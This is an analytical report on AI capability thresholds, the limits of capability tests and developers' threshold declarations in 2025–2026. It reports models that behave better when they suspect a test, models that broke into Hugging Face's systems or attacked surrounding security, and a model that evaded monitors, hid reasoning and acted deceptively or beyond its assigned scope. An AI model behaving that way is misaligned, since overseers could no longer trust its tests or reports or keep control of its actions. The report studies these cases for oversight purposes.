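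Quick tests can show that a model is safe but not that it is dangerous. Suppose 20 of every 100 models would help an attacker, and all 20 pass a quick test, along with 32 of the 80 harmless models. A model that fails is harmless, but a model that passes has a 20 in 52 chance of being dangerous, or about 38 per cent. If models improve until every harmless one passes too, a model that passes has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous, the same as before the test.

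Some of Anthropic's models have clearly come close to a capability threshold in biology, but no one could establish whether they had crossed it. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity" and had expected preset capability levels to be much clearer than they proved to be.

A trigger rule can specify in advance how to treat an ambiguous result. It could treat a model that passes the quick tests as over the threshold until a trial shows that its uplift is below a stated level. If that level were threefold, the rule would have lifted the extra safeguards on the models of mid-2025 after the trial by Hong and colleagues, because the upper end of the trial's interval for uplift was 2.62. A twofold level would have kept the safeguards in place. Anthropic has applied safeguards under uncertainty, but by its own choice. A written default would make it harder for the company to choose differently when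 safeguards cost more.

### Why a failed test proves little

Completing a task shows that a model can do it, but a failure may only reflect weak elicitation. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) makes separate forecasts for low and high elicitation for this reason. Testers also have to distinguish refusal from inability, since the two can look alike. A test result is therefore usually a lower bound on what the model can do.

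That bound applies only to the task tested. METR's *Notes*, a collection of informal research updates, reports that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written code changes that pass a well-known software benchmark's automatic checks. A high score can overstate a model's usefulness at work, just as the written biology tests overstated its usefulness in a laboratory.

A test also stops being informative when models reach its ceiling. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks behind its original time horizons took people eight hours or less. Once a model completes nearly all of them, its horizon could be 20 hours or 200. In April, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) suggested that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. METR kept the chart in use by adding much longer tasks, but Kinniment and colleagues still say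 the abilities that matter for automating AI research are getting harder to measure. They also added work that computers can't mark automatically. Newsroom America reported one such task, in which models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Such results depend on human judges, so they take longer to produce and are easier to dispute.

### Models that suspect a test

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before release. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that several properties that let people oversee AI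 systems are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. Anthropic looked for such changes by examining the model's internal activity, and found that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company says little about how large the effect was or whether it made the model look better or worse.

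In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when a line at the start of the prompt said that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, which went from 57 to 53 per cent. This was a few days' work on a single artificial task, and the author calls it very tentative. Still, the large drop should worry testers, because a model that behaves better when told it is being tested could seem safer in tests than it is in use.

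These figures measure how models behave rather than what they can do. A capability test would mislead in the same way only if a model deliberately did badly, and none of these figures measures that. METR's researchers compared 19 alignment tests with 36 capability tests and found that recent models increasingly tell the two apart, often because an environment looks fake. A model could therefore show its full ability in a coding test and its best behaviour in an honesty test. This is a greater problem when a developer accepts that a model has dangerous abilities and argues that it is safe because it behaves well, as one might for Anthropic's sabotage threshold.

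### Pretraining loss as an indicator

OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed an indicator that avoids some of these problems. Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in an enormous body of text. In reinforcement learning, it then practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts unfamiliar text after the first stage:

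loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

Here N is the number of tokens, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 0.90 means the model typically gave that token a probability of about 41 per cent, and a loss of 0.69 means about 50 per cent. Perplexity is the same measure on another scale.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most new AI abilities come from better prediction, so a measure of prediction can track general progress even when nobody knows which abilities to test for. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki's forecast that further transformative abilities will appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Developers can also take this measurement during training, before a model has learned to use tools or refuse requests, and without clever prompting. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*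 (Lorica, 2026) adds that the measure has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

OpenAI published the loss of 13 models, measured on its own unpublished code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If models become more dangerous as their loss falls, this acceleration is an important warning.

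But it leaves out the second stage of training. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, published in January 2025, that laws built around pretraining would miss gains from new reasoning methods. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, supplied evidence for this on 4 December when he published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. A Japanese summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists some of his figures.

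| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly equal to 3.6 and 3.7 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly equal to 3.5 and 3.7 | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly equal to 3.5 and 3.6 | 140 |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A threshold at 0.88 would have caught GPT-4.5 and missed o3, which scored 12 points higher. The failure also persisted for years. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss, although they came out nearly three years apart.

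Anthropic adapted the capability score from an index that combines many benchmarks. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains how the method puts models and benchmarks on a common scale, so that models need not all take the same tests. The score is imperfect too, because reinforcement learning often uses tasks that resemble benchmarks, and part of the rise from 127 to 149 may reflect practice at them. This doesn't make loss a suitable threshold, because an attacker benefits from a model's coding skill whichever stage of training produced it.

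The two kinds of measure also show different trends for 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's observation that OpenAI's loss broke from its earlier trend while two capability indices did not. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use longer outputs. Mowshowitz mentions another possibility, raised by the philosopher Toby Ord, that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. The cause is unsettled, and a regulator watching loss would see a sudden acceleration where the indices show steady growth.

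Companies also can't yet compare their losses with each other. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 900. The company that divides the passage into 1,000 tokens has a loss of 0.90 per token, while the one that divides it into 1,300 has a loss of 0.69 and appears to have reached Pachocki's range.

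Kaplan also objects on the grounds of incentives, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report. He argues that a developer could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model, and that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. He would also track overall ability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, so it has an interest in which measure others adopt, but its data support the objection about the second stage. Pachocki himself proposed using loss together with "other measurements". A sharp fall in loss is a good reason to start an assessment early, but developers should not skip an assessment because loss is flat.

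### What better measurement can and can't fix

Trigger regimes in other fields have also relied on measurements with large errors, including the accounts of failed American banks and the estimates for northern cod. But banks report in dollars and fishery scientists in tonnes, while capability tests have no shared unit. They also lack audit rules comparable to the accounting rules that determined how correcting errors in IndyMac's accounts changed its capital ratio. Bank accounts and fish estimates can be checked later, when someone sells a failed bank's assets or scientists survey the fish again. For a capability test, the later check could be a disaster, which developers hope will never happen.

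More time and money could fix some of these problems. Companies could measure loss per character on the same secret text, held by an auditor, so that differences in how models split text into tokens wouldn't affect the comparison. Larger trials would narrow the confidence intervals. A permanent laboratory that recruited novices all year could start testing a new model as soon as it was ready. If the laboratory reported its results at the end of the eight-week trial, software horizons would grow about 1.4-fold in that time, compared with more than fourfold in the nearly eight months the 2025 trial took to appear.

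Models are likely to once again exceed what the tests can measure. To compare models with people on 50 tasks that each take two months of full-time work, METR would need about 33,000 hours of skilled labour if two people attempted each task. That is more than 16 years of one person's working time. Doubling the length of the tasks would double the hours.

Test awareness may become a bigger problem, because models that understand their situation better will probably recognise tests more easily. Car regulators faced a version of this problem when Volkswagen's software recognised official emissions tests and reduced emissions only during them. Researchers exposed this by measuring cars' emissions on the road. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes similar monitoring of models during training and internal use, alongside fixed tests. This works for behaviour such as cheating, which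 occurs in ordinary work. It can't measure help with weapons, because a developer can't wait for a real attempt. Thresholds in biology will therefore continue to depend on harmless substitutes and on someone's judgement of how closely they resemble the real task.

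## AI thresholds reached so far, as judged by the developers

So far, AI developers have judged for themselves whether their models have reached a capability threshold. Since May 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have announced at least five times that a model had reached one or that they could not rule it out. Nearly everything outsiders know about these decisions comes from the two companies.

### Anthropic activates ASL-3

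When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it judged the model to be far enough below its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model would reach that threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use such weapons. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet had improved on test tasks related to biological weapons, and Anthropic expected its successors to come close to the threshold. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company then decided to give its next top model the ASL-3 safeguards, even if it had not yet established that the model needed them, because it wanted the safeguards ready in time and expected to need practice in running them.

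That model, Claude Opus 4, came out in May 2025. It did clearly better than its predecessor on some of the test tasks, and some outside testers told Anthropic that it performed differently in kind from any model they had tested before. Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, though it had not shown that it had. Anthropic explained at the launch that its policy required the higher standard for any model it had not found to be sufficiently far below the threshold. Doubt was therefore enough to activate the safeguards, unlike in the European deficit procedure of 2003, where a failure to agree stopped the case. A second new model, Claude Sonnet 4, had improved less and did not come near the threshold, so Anthropic was at least using its tests to tell models apart.

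Anthropic added classifiers, separate AI models that read users' requests and Claude's answers and block help with biological weapons. It offered rewards to outsiders who found ways around them. To protect the model's weights, it introduced more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must approve access and a limit on how fast data can leave the computers that store the weights. Because the weights are so large, this limit would slow a theft and make it easier to detect. Anthropic said the safeguards required "moderate" extra computing and wrongly blocked some requests. It kept the right to return Opus 4 to the older safeguards if further tests cleared the model, but nine months later its evidence on biology was still ambiguous.

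### OpenAI's High ratings in biology and cybersecurity

OpenAI took a similar approach to biology. It later said that in June 2025 it had set out how it would strengthen its safeguards because its models were approaching the High threshold. In July 2025 it released ChatGPT agent, which could carry out tasks on a computer, and as a precaution treated it as having reached that threshold. It has since treated the GPT-5 models the same way.

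Later test results don't settle whether the rating was necessary. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) compares several models with scientists. All of them beat the median expert's score of 22.1 per cent at solving problems in virology experiments, but none matched the median expert's 42 per cent at diagnosing errors planted in common laboratory procedures. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts refusals as successes so that a cautious model doesn't look less capable than it is. This rule makes a model more likely to cross the threshold, which suggests that OpenAI wasn't trying to stay below it.

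OpenAI also gave early warning in cybersecurity. In December 2025, its *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reported that its models' scores on capture-the-flag exercises, in which players break into practice systems, had risen from 27 to 76 per cent in three months. OpenAI said it would therefore plan as though each new model could be rated High. On 5 February 2026, it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex and rated it High.

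OpenAI studied past cyberattacks that did severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: finding useful flaws, carrying out a whole attack, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid detection. It had a test for each skill, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. OpenAI regarded passing them as necessary but not sufficient for the High level, partly because its practice networks had no defenders trying to stop the model. It rated the model High because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached that level.

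The previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, had fallen short on consistency. It scored 87 per cent on OpenAI's test of that skill, and its successor scored 90. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap was about three attempts out of 102. Those three attempts may not have decided the rating, because OpenAI also had results from other tests and the views of its own experts. But when margins are this narrow, the rating depends heavily on who interprets the results.

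OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex with automated monitoring and restricted access to its advanced abilities. Within days a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused the company of breaking its own framework. At the High level in cybersecurity, OpenAI is also supposed to protect against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use, and the group said it had apparently not done so. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the wording "ambiguous" and said it required this protection only for models that could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI judged from indirect tests that GPT-5.3-Codex could not, but conceded that it had no definitive way to measure this. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the text didn't look ambiguous to him. California law now requires large developers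 to follow their published frameworks, but the state's Attorney General would not say whether there was an investigation.

OpenAI's interpretation may be what the framework's drafters intended. But the company published its clarification in the same document that announced the release, so it decided what the rule meant the first time the rule applied, and chose the meaning that required less of the company.

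### Astra, from warning to release

The first public argument about whether a model had reached the Critical level followed an internal test in July 2026, in which two OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, and the other was a stronger, unreleased model. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026) quotes several experts who thought the models now fitted OpenAI's definition of Critical. The head of the Midas Project agreed on a plain reading, but said it was unclear whether the models had met the definition's condition that the flaws be "of all severity levels". OpenAI did not answer when Nolan asked whether the models were Critical. It later called Astra the first model it had placed at that level, so it evidently never rated either of them Critical.

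Astra had no part in the incident. After a few days of tests, OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity ability in Astra, and announced this the next day. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began to monitor every use of the model as an agent. It also said government agencies and outside safety organisations would test the model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this perhaps the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

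On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Most of the text dated from 2023, and models were now reaching levels that had been hypothetical then, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company had concentrated its monitoring on internal use and the largest training runs, and now wanted stronger safeguards at every stage of training. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Pachocki, the chief scientist, admitted that monitoring had not been running on the model that broke into Hugging Face because the company had underestimated what the model could do. This is the clearest known failure of self-assessment at either company, and it seems to have been an honest mistake.

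OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the cost of the computing it covers. When the monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This small internal trigger rule is better designed than the framework in one respect, because it calls for a pause when the teams are uncertain.

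OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. Astra scored perfectly on a public test of building attacks from known software flaws. Because some answers might have leaked into Astra's training data, OpenAI also built a test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol and found two unknown flaws while taking it. In expert-led assessments, it also developed working attacks on a hardened browser and operating system.

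The evidence that the safeguards were adequate is more mixed. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of harmful cyber requests designed to get past its training, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, so about one in 12 got past this layer of safeguards. In another test, GPT-5.6 Sol abandoned its task and tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56 per cent of runs, while Astra never tried to attack them. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to, and that it was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the card that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not show that the model is reliable in other settings.

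On 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that selected organisations got it first and that paying users were to follow within days. Only a small group of trusted testers got access to its most powerful cyber abilities. OpenAI acknowledged that the safeguards would interrupt some legitimate work, including the defence of computer networks.

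### What the threshold changed and what the incident changed

Press reports often treated OpenAI's measures that summer as a single pause. The company's own accounts make it possible to separate most of them.

| Measure | Main cause |
|---|---|
| Immediate pause of research runs in which models could execute code or reach the internet | Incident |
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models intended for release, including some Astra training | Incident |
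| Hold on the largest planned training run, until 28 August | Both, not clearly separated |
| Pause of Astra work that lacked the strictest security | Threshold |
| Monitoring of all Astra's tool use, beyond training and tests | Threshold |
| Limited access to Astra's strongest cyber abilities | Threshold |
| Rewriting of the framework | Both |

The incident led to the broadest pause. OpenAI stopped much of its model development for two weeks in response, Seetharaman reported for Reuters. The threshold then led to narrower restrictions on Astra and similar models. Reaching it was probably also less of a burden than it would have been in June, because OpenAI was already rebuilding the security of its research systems when the test results came in. Nobody can say how the company would have responded to the same results without the incident.

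The framework calls for development to halt at the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company described its slowdown as required by the framework. But OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra. In mid-August, some training and testing that already met the new requirements continued, while a significant number of other jobs waited. OpenAI had already finished the safeguards when it formally confirmed the rating, so a halt at that point would have had no effect.

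This is defensible, since the halt is meant to prevent work without safeguards, but it creates a loophole. A developer could keep saying it "cannot rule out" that a model has reached the Critical level while it builds the safeguards, then confirm the rating only when doing so no longer has any consequences. The framework would be harder to avoid if the full response applied as soon as the developer could not rule the level out, as it did under Anthropic's policy in 2025.

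### A redefined threshold and a cancelled release

Before February 2026, Anthropic had two thresholds for automated research. According to Williams and Freund, a model would cross the lower one if it could do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for Anthropic. The higher one required a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. If a model crossed the lower threshold, Anthropic had to produce an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

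The February rewrite dropped the pause commitment and replaced both thresholds with one. Williams and Freund note that this was the higher of the two, defined as two years of progress in one year. Anthropic no longer required itself to make the affirmative case, and instead recommended a similar argument to the whole industry. It had therefore removed the threshold that its models would have reached first, and the duty attached to it. Anthropic changed the definition of the remaining threshold in April and July, and determined in November that it had met that threshold.

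The changes have a reasonable explanation. It is hard to test whether a model can do a junior researcher's whole job, and Anthropic had admitted that its assessments were too subjective. A company that only wanted to avoid the threshold would not have declared in November that it had met the new one, especially on the basis of forecasts. But METR thought it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. The frequent changes also make the November decision hard to interpret, because outsiders can't tell whether the models improved enough to meet a fixed threshold or whether the threshold became easier or harder to meet. By November, the declaration led mainly to security projects, record-keeping and an outside review, and did not require Anthropic to make an affirmative case.

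On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October, for reasons unrelated to a capability threshold. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company found that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its assigned task without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than GPT-6 Astra on two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised scope and one on reporting what it had done.

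Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that the news came the day before OpenAI's developer conference and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. He thinks the decision was right but that a private company should not be the one to make it, because competitors have strong reasons to release anyway. The withdrawal is good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes give up revenue for safety, but weaker evidence for trigger rules, because the decision depended on how the model behaved and the company could have chosen a lower standard. Governments can also get developers to hold back without a threshold. In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to initially limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners, which Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes as the first request of its kind.

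### Did self-assessment work?

The five declarations differ in how certain the developer was and how much it gave up.

| Declaration | Basis | From warning to release | Known burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ASL-3, May 2025 | Could not rule it out | About 3 months | "Moderate" extra computing, some false alarms |
| OpenAI, High in biology, July 2025 | Precaution | About 1 month | Stronger safeguards and more testing |
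| OpenAI, High in cybersecurity, February 2026 | Could not rule it out | 8 weeks | Monitoring, restricted access |
| OpenAI, Critical in cybersecurity, September 2026 | Tests and expert assessment | 4 weeks | Paused work, costly monitoring, restricted access |
| Anthropic, automated research, November 2026 | Forecasts and rate of progress | Not tied to a release | Security projects, outside review |

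On a favourable reading, the companies made these declarations against their own interest. In the first three cases, nobody could have proved that the model had crossed the threshold, so a developer looking for an excuse could have waited for better evidence. Instead, Anthropic and OpenAI accepted extra costs and annoyed some customers. With Astra, OpenAI also accepted a delay, and it published its doubts within a day of forming them.

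But a high rating has some commercial value, because it advertises a model's ability. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announcing GPT-5.3-Codex as "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", which is more definite than the system card's wording. Jackson expected some people to dismiss the GPT-6.1 withdrawal as publicity too, but he doubted that it was, partly because investors had been reacting badly to news about unsafe models.

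A more sceptical reading is that the thresholds took effect only where the companies could respond without much difficulty. For the first three declarations, the safeguards were ready at launch and neither company announced a delay. Other parts of the frameworks had less effect. OpenAI interpreted its rule on misbehaving models narrowly in February and did not rate the July models Critical. Anthropic removed its lower research threshold, and it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats covered by its ASL-3 security standard in the month the standard took effect. Similarly, European governments opened deficit procedures far more readily than they imposed fines.

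This reading explains more of the record because it accounts for the rules that the companies softened as well as the ones they followed, but it doesn't show that they acted in bad faith. A developer that prepares its safeguards early can adopt them without much difficulty when it needs them, which is how a trigger regime is supposed to work. To tell good preparation from convenience, we would need a case in which a model clearly crossed a threshold while the safeguards were still a year from ready.

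Declaring that a threshold has been reached is weak evidence of a developer's conscientiousness when the response requires little. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose a conscientious developer always declares, while an opportunistic one always declares when the response requires little but only half the time when it would lose a month. Both would have made the first three declarations, so someone who began with even odds that the developer was conscientious would still have even odds. The Astra declaration is twice as likely from a conscientious developer, which raises the odds to two to one in favour of conscientiousness. The calculation leaves out the narrow interpretations and removed thresholds, which would lower the odds again.

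The list of declarations also omits any model that crossed a threshold without its developer noticing or saying so. Bank examiners could check the accounts of failed banks to find which had overstated their capital. Nobody has done the equivalent for unreleased AI models, so the share of crossings that developers declared is unknown. The July incident suggests that they did not declare every crossing, if the experts Nolan quotes were right about those models.

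A few decisions by two companies also don't show how either would decide under other managers or stronger competition. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI's head of safety systems and two other people who had led its safety work had recently left. It also quotes Helen Toner, a former board member, who thought the Astra pause could be a guide for the future. She argued that what matters is that developers give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to. Developers made all five declarations so far by choice.

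## Outside assessments and confidential evidence

Shortly before Anthropic declared that it had met its automated-research threshold, METR, an outside organization, checked Anthropic's reading of that threshold against the company's confidential data. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a small METR team studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. On 5 November, METR published a review of what Anthropic had written about its mid-July models and a separate assessment of the pace in October.

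### How close 1.97 is to 2

Anthropic would meet the threshold if it had a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, but it says its newest model does not seem close to that. It would also meet the threshold if its pace of progress doubled, provided that, as Zinner explains, automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration. The doubling is meant as an early warning that AI may soon improve faster than people can supervise it. METR could therefore conclude that the July models posed little catastrophic risk and still think it plausible that they had crossed the threshold.

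In August Anthropic told the public that its leading indicators showed an acceleration of "less than a factor of 2". It added that it was "less confident in this assessment" than before, as the technology news site SiliconANGLE reported. Anthropic expressed more uncertainty in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate there was just below two, and that the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

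At 1.97 times the old pace, a company makes about 23.6 months' worth of progress in a year, which is about 11 days' worth short of the 24-month threshold. Nobody can measure AI progress that precisely, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public statement matched its best estimate but left out how small the margin was. A bank with a capital ratio of 2.03 per cent could also truthfully say it was above the 2 per cent line, but it has to publish the ratio.

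Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. METR objected that Anthropic had ruled out a crossing too firmly.

### The pace in October

For the October assessment, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, training metrics, staffing data and forecasts for a future model. METR also interviewed about 15 employees. It did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR depends on donations and accepts no payment from AI companies, though the companies give it free access to their models.

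METR's main analysis used Anthropic's capability score, which had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If this is an ordinary 95 per cent interval, there is very roughly a 40 per cent chance that the true figure was above 2. The interval allows only for errors in each model's score. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models.

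Access to internal data affected the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that an earlier estimate of about 1.7 rose to 1.9 once METR added recent internal models. Someone who saw only released models could still argue that the underlying pace had not changed. Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was moving about twice as fast as before, but said they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

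The team was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of it to AI. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Outsiders can make only a rough check. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted report, calculated how much AI would have to help researchers for overall progress to double. Anthropic's earlier 35-fold yearly growth came from 4.2 times as much computing power and an 8.4-fold gain from better methods. If computing power keeps growing at the same rate, better methods have to supply all the extra progress:

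speed-up in methods = (2 × ln 35 − ln 4.2) / ln 8.4 ≈ 2.7

Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, labour has to grow about sevenfold (2.7 squared) to produce a 2.7-fold acceleration. Cotra's range is four to nine, which she raises to about ten because discoveries become harder to make. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work. The figures are similar, but the staff voted with emoji, and the calculation can't show that AI caused the acceleration because it assumes that AI did.

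Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In filings for its planned sale of shares, Anthropic told investors on 2 November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold and declared on 10 November that it had. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so the public learned of a safety determination from a document written for investors. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's text, so it presumably knew the findings before 5 November, but nobody outside the company can tell whether they influenced the determination.

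### What Anthropic removed

METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redacted material includes METR's reasons for thinking AI was the main cause and its analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress. It also includes forecasts for future models, which matter especially because Anthropic based its November determination on its own expectations for such models.

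Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive. As Responsible Scaling Officer, he is one of the two people who decide whether Anthropic has reached a threshold. METR reported the company's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

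Anthropic has not always used its power to redact. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that the company could have vetoed the review but removed nothing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, reports no important redactions beyond those it marks. The difference probably lies in the subject, since rivals would gain more from learning why a company's research is speeding up than from reading an argument about whether its models behave well.

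On 15 October Anthropic announced new terms that give six METR employees nearly the same access as its own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). It can still require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

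### What banks and governments publish

American banks publish their accounts every quarter, so anyone can divide a bank's capital by its assets and see how close the bank is to a threshold. Examiners also rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 on its capital, loans, management, earnings, access to cash and exposure to market changes. They tell the bank its rating, but the bank is not allowed to publish it. In the financial crisis, these confidential ratings typically showed trouble months before the published capital figures did.

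The secrecy has limits. Every quarter the FDIC publishes the number and combined assets of banks with the two worst ratings, without naming them. When a bank's failure causes a large loss, an inspector general publishes its past ratings, so that people can judge the examiners. That is how the public learned that IndyMac still had the second-best rating in 2007.

European governments publish their deficits and national output, so anyone can check whether a deficit is within the limit of 3 per cent of output, though the published figures can be wrong. In October 2009 a new Greek government raised its estimate of that year's deficit from 3.7 to 12.5 per cent of output. Eurostat had already published reservations about Greek figures several times, which warned readers not to trust them even though Eurostat had no correct figure to offer.

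Anthropic's determination resembles a bank examiner's rating more than a capital ratio, because it depends on judgement about many kinds of evidence. The important difference is that an outside supervisor makes the confidential judgement about a bank, while Anthropic makes it about its own work.

### Would publication do harm?

Supervisors keep ratings secret mainly because bad news can lead depositors to withdraw their money and bring down a bank that might have survived. On 26 June 2008 Senator Charles Schumer released a letter expressing concern about IndyMac, and depositors withdrew about $1.3 billion over the next 11 business days. The OTS blamed him for the bank's failure. The Treasury's inspector general concluded that the run had affected when IndyMac failed, but that the underlying cause was the way it did business.

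Publishing bad news can also calm people. In May 2009, American supervisors released stress test results for 19 of the largest banks and told ten of them to raise about $75 billion in total. Markets steadied, partly because the government had promised capital to any bank that could not raise it privately.

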